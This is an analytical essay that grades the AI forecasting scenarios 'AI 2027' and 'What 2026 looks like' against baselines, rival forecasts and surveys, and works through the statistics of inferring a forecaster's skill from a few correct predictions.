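The result depends on how one averages. The team graded 15 numerical predictions, with a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the team considers a less useful guide than what AI can do. Combining the predictions by category gave a pace of 0.58 to 0.66. This adjustment seems sensible, and it made the team's own record look worse.

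In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9, with a central figure of 0.75. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the team had also changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also split its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research into separate figures for public and internal models.

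One of the dropped benchmark predictions missed badly, so removing it probably raised the average. Most of the computing predictions were on pace, so removing those may have lowered it. Dropping them is reasonable for the team's main purpose, which is to estimate when the rest of its scenario might happen, because old predictions are little help in measuring today's speed. But anyone judging the team's track record should keep them, and should grade the same list at both dates before concluding that reality has caught up with the scenario.

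To turn a pace into a date, the team stretches the scenario's timetable. The scenario reaches an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, at about the start of 2027. At a constant pace $m$, the real date would be

$$2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{m}$$

A pace of 0.65 gives the very end of 2027, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) rounds to 2028. A pace of 0.75 gives mid-2027, and 0.9 gives March 2027. The February grading also considered a possible slowdown in the growth of computing and research staff. That moved the later part of the story, which runs from full coding automation to superintelligence, from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

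### What a pace of 0.65 says about the baselines

If 0.65 meant that 65% of the predicted change happened, the scenario would have missed by 35% of the predicted change and the no-change baseline by 65%. For any share $r$ up to 1, the skill score against no change would be $2 - 1/r$, the same formula as for the hit rate on claims of change. The scenario would beat the baseline only if $r$ were above 0.5, and it would score 0.46 at 0.65 and 0.67 at 0.75.

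The team's multiplier measures speed, so it compares how long the same change took in the scenario and in reality. When the scenario came out, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In the scenario, a company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it by October. The fictional company took two to three months and OpenAI took about six, so OpenAI moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace.

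The pace of progress equals the share of the predicted change that occurred only when the quantity moves in a straight line. Suppose a scenario has revenue growing tenfold in a year, and actual revenue follows the same curve at 0.65 times the predicted pace. Revenue then grows by a factor of $10^{0.65}$, or about 4.5, which is only 39% of the predicted increase in dollars. A forecast of no change would therefore have been closer in dollars, but the scenario is closer on a logarithmic scale, where the share is 65%.

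An average pace can also hide the quantities on which a forecast of no change was closer than the scenario's. If three quantities run at a pace of 1 and two at 0.125, the average is 0.65, but if progress is linear, the no-change forecast is still closer on two of the five.

The multiplier also can't show whether the scenario was more accurate than a trend baseline, because it compares reality only with the scenario. Suppose a trend rule predicted a share $q$ of the change that the scenario predicted. The rule misses by $|r-q|$, and the scenario misses by $1-r$. At $r = 0.65$, any trend rule that predicted between 30% and 100% of the scenario's change would have been more accurate than the scenario. At $r = 0.75$, the range is 50% to 100%. A scenario that is somewhat too fast can therefore be much more accurate than a no-change forecast but less accurate than an ordinary extrapolation, so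 we have to look at the individual quantities.

### Two benchmarks

*Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) points out that the scenario's chapter on mid-2025 gives only two concrete numbers, both benchmark scores. One is 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. According to AI Futures Project, the starting score was 72% and the best score achieved was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, so only 19% of the predicted change took place. The scenario missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5, which gives the scenario a skill score of −3.2.

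This verdict depends on the starting score. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* gives a best score of around 65% at publication and 75% later. With those figures, the scenario and the no-change baseline both miss by 10 points.

The trend baseline is even less stable. According to Epoch AI, the best score was 55% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and 71.7% afterwards. A straight line from 55% in early December to 72% in April reaches about 89% by early August, which is further from the actual score than the scenario's forecast and gives the scenario a skill score of 0.28. A line that starts just after o3 is almost flat and reaches about 72%, which gives the scenario a skill score of −3.8. Since the scenario did better than one version of the trend and much worse than the other, these results don't show that it beat the trend.

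The second number is 65% on OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer. The best score at publication was 38%. At the time of the critical post in mid-2025, reaching 65% would have taken a jump of roughly 20 points that no company had announced, so the no-change baseline was probably closer. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 62% on 29 September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% four days later. Against the September score, the scenario missed by 3 points and the baseline by 24, for a skill score of 0.88, so checking a couple of months later turned a probable loss into a clear win. The scores aren't strictly comparable, though, because OSWorld's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in July.

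For forecasts only a few months ahead, no change is a strong rival, since a new model can arrive just after the deadline.

### Revenue and time horizons

The scenario did much better on revenue. It predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion a year earlier. It also found that many forecasters at the time were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, so doubling and tripling were both available as baselines before the scenario came out.

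| Forecast for the end of 2025 | OpenAI's revenue rate | Miss in doublings | Skill score of "AI 2027" against it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "AI 2027" | $18 billion | 0.15 | |
| No change since the end of 2024 | $5.5 billion | 1.86 | 0.92 |
| Doubling each year | $11 billion | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Tripling each year | $16.5 billion | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The scenario's win over tripling is sensitive to the starting figure. If that figure had been $6 billion, tripling would have given $18 billion, the same as the scenario's number. Tripling was also an ordinary assumption, since Epoch AI's *AI 2030* describes it as the present trend for AI companies.

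AI 2027 next predicts that a leading company will have $55 billion in revenue in 2026. The baseline, which triples $5.5 billion each year for two years, gives $49.5 billion. Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Fortune, so both figures were too low, though the scenario's was slightly closer.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, presents a different difficulty because the result depends on which forecast curve is used. AI Futures Project found that the horizon at 80% success had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its April 2025 model. But the graph the team had shown readers contained an error, and the horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the faster curve on that graph.

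We can compare both versions with the long-run trend, using Greenblatt's doubling times of 135 days for 2025 and 210 days historically. If the 2025 rate held all year, the historical trend would have predicted about 64% of the year's doublings, a miss of 36%. The corrected trajectory easily beats that with a miss of about 4%, but the published curve does worse, overshooting by at least 50%. This is only a rough check because Greenblatt's figures are for the 50% horizon. The correction looks honest, but a track record should be based on the published curve.

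The scenario's claims about uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research, received one of the lowest grades. The team had overestimated uplift at the start of the story, before METR ran a trial in which early-2025 tools made experienced programmers slower. That error makes progress since then look slower than it was. Suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4, and it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.25. The increase is the same, but 1.25 is only a quarter of the way from 1.2 to 1.4. AI Futures Project replied to one reader that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. That is a fair point about speed, but the scenario was still wrong about how useful AI was when the scenario came out.

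### The AI Digest survey

Trend rules can't show whether other informed people expected the same things. The best source on what they expected is AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025, which had 421 respondents, including Cotra. Epoch AI reports the medians and outcomes, and the last column below compares the median forecast with a forecast of no change. The starting values include o3's results where those changed the record.

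| Measure at the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's skill score against no change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
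| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.66 (in doublings) |

The median beat a no-change forecast on all six and was almost exactly right on two. It is a much stronger baseline than the expert panels of 2021 and 2022.

Three of these measures overlap with the scenario's main numbers. On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were too high. The scenario predicted 85% by the middle of the year and the survey 88% by the end of it, so neither has a clear advantage. On OSWorld, the scenario did somewhat better. It predicted 65% by the middle of the year, which AI systems passed in early October, while the survey's median was only 60% by the end of December. But the scenario started from a known score of 38%, and the survey from 24.5%.

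The scenario forecast revenue better than the survey, but its lead shrinks when both are compared on the combined revenue of three companies. Its $18 billion for one company missed by 0.15 doublings, while the survey's median for all three was below $18 billion and missed by 0.93. The combined figure was harder to forecast because Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI. Applying the scenario's implied growth for OpenAI, about 3.3-fold, to the three companies' actual starting total of $6.4 billion gives about $21 billion. That misses by 0.54 doublings, for a skill score of 0.42 against the survey.

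Even this comparison favors the scenario, because the survey's forecasts came a few months earlier and the organisers had given respondents an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Tripling the correct total would have given $19.2 billion, and the skill score falls to 0.19 when measured against that figure.

AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of expert opinion either. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Many therefore shared the outlook of "AI 2027". Beating them would show that the scenario's team knew more than its own community, which is a harder test than beating the public. But on these three measures the team has a modest lead at most, and newer information could explain it.

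The survey also shows that a good year of forecasts is weak evidence of being right about the long run. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who disagreed by a decade or more about when the machines would arrive made about equally good forecasts for the next twelve months.

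### A longer timeline from FutureSearch

A rival forecast from the company FutureSearch appeared alongside "AI 2027" in April 2025, so neither had the benefit of later information. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the "AI 2027" team's models in Berkeley and adapted them. They concluded that a superhuman coder, an AI that matches the best engineers at any coding task but works much faster and more cheaply, would not arrive until about 2032. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress.

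Nobody can score this forecast until such a coder exists or 2032 has passed, but later revisions give a hint. For most of the first year, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards FutureSearch's forecast of 2032. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median moved later to 2029 and Lifland's to around 2032. In April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier because METR's time horizons were growing faster and coding agents had impressed them. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its own forecast one year earlier, to 2031.

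The same review lists parallels between the story and events, but states that it has no way to count how many details were right. In the closest parallel, the scenario's AI becomes good at hacking because it was trained to code. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and it attributed this to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic limited access to about 40 organisations. OpenBrain takes a similar step in the scenario by keeping a model to itself, but in January 2027, about nine months later.

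Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, companies sideline staff who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the US defense secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. Both involve safety and politics, but the scenario's event concerns employees, while the real one concerned a whole company, which a judge then protected. The scenario also has the government and the leading company begin on good terms. A reader would not have predicted this dispute from the April 2025 text alone, but could easily find a sentence that resembles it after learning of the dispute.

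### Lunt's slow-progress list

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) is closer to a no-change baseline that someone actually believed. Lunt, a programmer, thought the scenario was far too fast and listed about 20 predictions for the end of 2027. Lunt predicted that AI would not meaningfully improve itself, outperform most coders or substantially speed up software projects, and that it would make no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. People would broadly acknowledge that language models were reaching a plateau. None of the scenario's dramatic events would happen, from Chinese spies stealing a model to talk of nationalising AI.

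Lunt argues that language models are good at recall and step-by-step processing but bad at the unconscious search for new connections that produces jokes, inventions and discoveries. More training would improve the first two abilities but do little for the search. Lunt also examined the team's forecast of how fast AI would advance after the superhuman coder, and found that its statistics rested on guesses.

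Lifland's reply matters more for grading than the list itself. He agreed with most of the list as the median case but rejected some items, including the claims about jokes and a plateau. He put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw only about a 20% chance of progress that fast or faster. He also conceded that the forecasts involved a lot of guesswork and should have carried a clearer warning. Kokotajlo replied that the whole team expected timelines longer than 2027, and asked for Lunt's own median. Lunt gave 2050 for the superhuman coder and called the number essentially worthless.

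An author who gives the scenario's timetable a 20% chance should be penalized less than someone who is sure of it if the timetable fails. If a superhuman coder does not arrive by March 2027, a forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 100% gets 1. If it does arrive, the scores are 0.64 and 0. Lifland expected a pace below 1. Either the scenario or his forecast could therefore get credit whatever happens, because a fast outcome would support the scenario and a slow one would match his median. A grader should decide beforehand which of the two to score.

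Grading Lunt's list before its deadline is unfair in a different way, because a prediction that something will not happen by the end of 2027 can be proved wrong early but not right, the reverse of a prediction that something will happen. In late 2026 the list therefore has failures but no confirmed successes. The claim about scientific breakthroughs looks wrong, since AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August. The claim about a plateau also looks weak. The predictions about spies, nationalisation and full automation of research still have a year to run.

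### Coding automation, China and the easy claims

In February the team judged that most of the scenario's events without numbers were on pace. In the scenario, companies advertise agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, with examples such as ordering a burrito, but few people use them. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, showed it booking a trip, and struggled to win users. Coding agents took off, as they did in the scenario. The team calls the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate.

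The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was a miss. It has the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority by mid-2026. The team thinks it would have heard if this had happened. The no-change baseline gets this right, and FutureSearch also noticed China's absence. The scenario's claim that Chinese models are about six months behind held up better, although the team graded it forgivingly. An early version of the August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), measured the gap at about four months and called the claim basically right, and the corrected version kept that verdict after changing the gap to seven months.

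The scenario also put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, while the real lead was no more than two months. It described the company's security as good enough to stop organised criminals and insiders, a level the team doubts Anthropic or OpenAI has reached.

Critics say the early successes were easy to predict. In mid-2025 one website tracking the scenario reported 100% accuracy, and *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* objected that the claims behind this figure were obvious, very general or already true in April. The team partly agrees. In its February review, it notes that a passage on the written rules companies give their models was already accurate at publication, and calls it an easy prediction. The no-change baseline does as well as the scenario on claims that were already true, so they should add nothing to the scenario's skill score.

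At least one early claim was harder to get right. In the story, by late 2025 AI could substantially help terrorists make biological weapons. The AI Digest survey had asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of this kind of risk from medium to high during the year, and the median answer was 30%. OpenAI did raise it. Under the betting rule described earlier, a correct call at those odds earns 2.3 points, more than 40 times as many as a correct call on a claim that everybody considers 95% likely. One reader objected that the companies' statements were precautionary, and that there is less evidence of AI helping with laboratory work than with knowledge. Even so, this was a specific call that a well-informed group thought unlikely.

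The team says its largest error was about public attention to AI, which rose much less than it predicted on the poll it had chosen. The survey's respondents also overestimated the rise. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. The team has suggested leaving this category out when calculating the pace, because public attention does not make AI advance faster. Leaving it out makes sense for forecasting dates, but a record of the team's accuracy should include it.

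### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The scenario stays fairly close to existing trends up to 2026 and departs from them once AI begins to accelerate its own development. By late 2026 there was some evidence on this part of the scenario. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores the forecasts of several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were a little too optimistic. In March 2025, a month before the scenario came out, Todd had published figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and these were also too low. A trend baseline with almost the same information cutoff as the scenario therefore erred in the direction the scenario implies.

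METR's October assessment of Anthropic found progress at about twice its earlier rate, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario. A baseline that extends the old trend at a constant rate includes no such speed-up, so if the estimate is right, the scenario clearly beats it on this claim.

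The estimate is very uncertain because METR's range for the overall acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, in the central case, but could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. The low figure would probably put reality behind the scenario again. In August the team still graded uplift, the scenario's most important claim, as far behind schedule, relying partly on employee surveys and its own judgement, but three months later evidence from one company moved it from late to early.

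The authors changed their forecasts accordingly. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace even the best human researchers before 2029. By 10 November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down.

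## How much a few graded scenarios can show about skill

Spicer's grading of "What 2026 looks like" found 19 of 35 claims right, a hit rate of 54%. We can treat those claims as a sample of everything Kokotajlo might have predicted with the same method. If each claim is independent of the others, the standard error of the hit rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.543 \times 0.457}{35}} \approx 0.084$$

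The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 38% to 71%. The same grades could therefore come from a writer who is usually wrong or one who is right seven times in ten. The interval also does not account for disagreement about the grades.

Comparisons with a baseline are shakier, because only the claims on which the two forecasts disagree can show which is better. In the ten-claim comparison, the essay and its contemporaries disagreed on three claims, and the essay won two. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time. Against the no-change baseline, the essay won seven claims out of nine, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 9% of the time. On the more lenient reading, the essay won five out of seven, and the chance of doing at least that well by coin toss is 23%.

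Counting hits also ignores how confident each forecaster was. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls it an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters. Suppose one person gives each event in a series a 90% chance, another gives each a 60% chance, and 90% of the events happen. Both rated every event more likely than not, so their hit rates are identical, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.18 (lower is better).

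### Claims that share a premise

The claims in a scenario are not independent. Paying customers for chatbots, larger training budgets and public hype all become more likely if language models improve quickly, and less likely if they don't. If every pair of claims has a correlation $r$, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent claims that would carry as much information, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

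Even a correlation of 0.2 between claims matters when there are 35 of them, because its effect accumulates across 595 pairs. If the hit rate is 54%, learning that one claim came true raises the chance that another did to 63%.

| Correlation between claims | 35 claims are worth | 350 claims are worth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 35 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
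| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the 35 claims provide about as much evidence as 4.5 independent ones, and a 95% interval suited to such small samples runs from roughly 18% to 86%. The last column is more discouraging because a scenario's effective sample size can never exceed $1/r$, however long the scenario is. Adding ten times as much detail therefore gives the grader almost no more evidence.

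Nobody has measured the correlation for AI scenarios, and it surely differs between pairs of claims. The essay's revenue forecast depends more on the quality of chatbots than its chip dispute does. A grader could group the claims by the premise they depend on and report how many premises held, which is cruder than the formula but doesn't require guessing $r$.

### One success among many writers

Suppose 50 people each publish a scenario with five bold calls. Each call has a 10% chance of coming true, independently of the rest, and none of the writers has any special insight. The chance that a particular writer gets at least three right is

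$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

Each writer has a 0.86% chance of doing this, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does it is $1 - (1-0.0086)^{50}$, or about 35%. With 200 writers it is 82%. Readers would remember the successful writer's scenario, and somebody would probably grade it.

A shared premise makes such successes far more common. Suppose each call can come true only if AI progress is fast, which has a 20% chance, and that each call then has a 50% chance. Every call still has a 10% chance overall, but a writer's chance of getting three or more right is now 10%, almost 12 times as high. If all 50 writers assume fast progress, there is an 80% chance that none of them succeeds and a 20% chance that about 25 do.

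Even a contest with 100 questions may not identify the best forecasters. Aldous simulated tournaments in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for the same 100 events. Their typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants' probabilities varied more, and among so many contestants, a few happened to err in the direction of what occurred.

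The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors, which is probably closer to AI forecasting. Aldous also points out that the simulated errors were independent, while real people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. The simulation is still a reason not to assume that someone at the top of a long list got there through skill.

Kokotajlo's rivals are hard to count. Hardly anyone else wrote a dated, year-by-year story in 2021, which limits how much this kind of luck could explain. But there were a great many lectures, short stories and forum comments, and readers might have been just as impressed by one of those if it had turned out to be accurate.

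### Which records people grade

Most of the futurists whose records people have graded were already famous. Ray Kurzweil is the best example. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* assessed his predictions because several businesses relied on the credibility of his vision, including a school that charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course.

In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, which graded his 1999 predictions about 2009, a commenter listed reasons why graders and Kurzweil himself might disagree. Only charitable readers will accept a vague prediction as basically true. Misunderstandings also tend to lower Kurzweil's score, because a garbled prediction is more likely to be false than true. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, would have put the hit rate at 10% to 20% instead of about half.

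Thirty-four volunteers, including Kokotajlo, judged 105 statements drawn from the same 1999 book's predictions about 2019. On average they rated about 24% true or weakly true, 65% false or weakly false, and the rest undecidable. They agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of them false and all about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people. One mistaken premise had produced several failures, as we would expect from the formula for correlated claims. Luck could also work in Kurzweil's favour. Two of the failed statements, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, seem to have come true a year later because of the pandemic.

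Other graders have chosen similar subjects. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field to a paper on the drives that AI systems might develop. The blogger Dan Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku a hit rate of 3%, but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, Buckminster Fuller's too few, and most of Jacque Fresco's too far in the future. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, picked Kahn and Wiener's book because it was among the most famous and respected works of its kind.

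Choosing forecasters who became famous for being right biases the record. The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoided this problem by committing himself in advance, so he couldn't drop a bad year unnoticed. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight that run to 2050, and he began grading them exactly a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

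### Why long-range records are so thin

Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found very little he could use. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reports that nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies seems to have gone back to check their accuracy. Most arguments on the subject consist of anecdotes, with optimists listing a few old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists a few that failed badly.

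Many of the old forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew during and after that period, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, but it is unclear what counts as a city, and the available sources didn't give a figure for that exact year.

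Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and few had much incentive to be accurate. Graders usually had no baseline to compare the forecasts with. When some methods did better than others, the studies could seldom show why, and Muehlhauser was unsure how much any of the studies applied to the forecasts a grantmaker needs. He commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts to avoid these problems, but found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

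AI scenarios cover only a few years, so graders don't have to wait as long, and "AI 2027" includes numbers. But "What 2026 looks like" has most of the defects on Muehlhauser's list, and there is no body of older essays from which to estimate how often such scenarios succeed.

### How far one success should move a reader

With no such body of evidence, a reader has to start from a guess about how common skill is and update it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

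$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{skill})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{no skill})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a skilled writer gets each bold call right 30% of the time and an unskilled one 10%. If the calls are independent, the skilled writer has a 16.3% chance of getting at least three of five right and the unskilled writer has a 0.86% chance, so the likelihood ratio is about 19. A reader who thinks 10% of writers are skilled starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a given writer is skilled. After the reader learns that the writer got at least three right, those odds rise to about 19 to 9, which is a probability of 68%.

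The same record is much weaker evidence of skill if all the calls depend on a shared premise. Suppose a skilled writer's premise about the pace of progress has a 60% chance of being right and an unskilled writer's has a 20% chance. Each call has a 50% chance of coming true if the premise holds and no chance if it fails. The chances for a single call are still 30% and 10%, but the chances of three or more hits are now also 30% and 10%, so the ratio between the two writers' chances of such a record falls from 19 to 3.

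| Prior probability of skill | After the success, independent calls | After the success, shared premise |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 28% | 6% |
| 10% | 68% | 25% |
| 30% | 89% | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |

The failure of many rival writers is not, by itself, a reason to shrink the update further. Suppose 500 writers, 50 of them skilled, make independent calls. We should expect about 8.2 successes among the skilled writers and 3.9 among the rest, so 68% of the successful writers are skilled, the same as before. A large crowd makes at least one lucky success more likely, but if skill is equally common in it, the crowd also contains more skilled people.

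The number of rivals matters if only one person in the crowd is skilled. The prior probability that a particular writer is that person is then 10% in a crowd of 10, 2% in a crowd of 50 and 0.5% in a crowd of 200. After the writer succeeds with independent calls, the probability rises to 68%, 28% and 9% respectively.

Leaving out a writer's own misses distorts the result more than leaving out the rivals. If the three hits came from 20 bold calls instead of five, an unskilled writer had a 32% chance of getting at least three and a skilled one had a 96% chance, so the likelihood ratio is again only about 3. Spicer counted the misses in "What 2026 looks like", so the shared premise is the larger problem for that scenario. Nearly all of its technical successes required language models to improve quickly, which makes a ratio near 3 more plausible than one near 19. With a ratio of 3, a reader who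 gave Kokotajlo a 10% chance of being skilled would move to about 25%, and one who began at 50% would move to 75%.

### Where forecasters have shown lasting skill

Some forecasters are reliably better than others, and researchers could show this because they had enough questions. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers the tournament's first two years, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, attempting an average of 121 questions each.

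The design avoided several problems that arise in grading scenarios. IARPA chose the questions, so forecasters couldn't restrict themselves to favourite subjects, although they could skip some questions. Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score on a question with everyone else's, so picking easy questions gave no advantage. People who did well on some questions tended to do well on others. The scores had an internal consistency of 0.88, whereas pure luck would give about zero.

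The researchers also picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when each had tried about 15. On the remaining questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart. This gap was an average over large groups, however, and many people must have been in the wrong group.

Kokotajlo reviewed this evidence in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), two years before he wrote his scenario. He reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, kept that status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* adds that the top group didn't slip back towards the average in either of two successive years.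 We would expect them to slip back if their first results had been mostly luck.

Those figures somewhat overstate individual skill, because the organisers put superforecasters into elite teams, and working in a team improves accuracy. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives lower correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's leaderboard ranks in successive seasons. But it also reports a test of 515 people who worked alone, which split each person's questions at random into two halves of about 21. The correlation between accuracy on the two halves was 0.75, which teamwork can't explain.

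The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how a test's reliability changes with its length, can be used to apply these results to scenarios. If 121 questions give a reliability of 0.88, then 35 similar questions would give about 0.68, and 4.5 would give about 0.21. Writers' scores on one scenario with 4.5 claims would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.21 with their scores on another. This is a rough guide, because claims in AI scenarios may tell us more or less about skill than IARPA's questions did.

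The tournament can't show that anyone is good at writing scenarios. Its questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts were for one to six months ahead. Kokotajlo warned that the research did not directly address how predictable advanced AI is. He also thought that storytelling, which means building a detailed scenario and judging how plausible it feels, was unpromising by itself, although Tetlock saw some value in combining it with other methods.

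Skill on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, so their record didn't help in choosing between the more and less worried views.

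### "AI 2027" as a second test

A second scenario by the same author is an out-of-sample test, because its outcomes played no part in the choice of author. This removes one kind of selection. People may have noticed "What 2026 looks like" because it was turning out well, but "AI 2027" was famous within weeks, before anyone could know how accurate it would be, so graders would have written about it whether it succeeded or failed.

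However, both scenarios assume fast progress in language models, and their timetables overlap in 2025 and 2026. In the shared-premise example, once the first success has convinced the reader that progress is fast, each new prediction has a 50% chance of being right, whether or not the writer is skilled. Skilled and unskilled writers are then equally likely to get three out of five right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a second success adds no evidence of skill.

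That is the extreme case. Progress could have plateaued after April 2025, as Lunt predicted, so "AI 2027" gets some credit for assuming that it would continue. If a skilled writer had an 80% chance of being right about this and an unskilled one 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, which raises a reader's probability that the writer is skilled from 25% to 31%. Even this may be too much credit, because most respondents to the AI Digest survey held a similar view.

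The second scenario can provide more evidence about skill on questions that fast progress doesn't settle, such as whether AI companies raise their ratings of biological risk, whether the Chinese government leads a national project, and whether the public becomes alarmed. The scenario was right about the risk ratings, an outcome the survey's respondents had given a 30% chance, but has so far been wrong about China and public attention.

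A failure would have been easier to interpret. If AI progress had stopped in 2025, readers would have learned that the author stayed confident in the premise after it had stopped being useful. "AI 2027" also had several authors, and no grader can tell which of them supplied the accurate parts. A better test of Kokotajlo's own skill would be a scenario he wrote about another subject, or one he wrote alone that predicted a slowdown which then happened.

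### Hits too specific for luck

An admirer can reply that a few specific and unexpected hits could be better evidence than a long list of ordinary ones. Nobody would need 35 examples to be impressed by a person who wrote down next week's winning lottery numbers.

This is right in principle. If the baseline gives an event a 5% chance and a skilled writer's predictions of that kind come true 40% of the time, one hit has a likelihood ratio of 8. Two independent hits give 64, and three give 512. On ordinary claims, where an unskilled writer is right 50% of the time and a skilled one 60%, each hit has a ratio of 1.2, so it takes more than 11 of them to equal one unexpected hit.

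Misses also count, but less than hits do. Each failed call at 5% multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. A writer with two hits and five misses at 5% has a combined ratio of 6.4, compared with 64 for the two hits alone.

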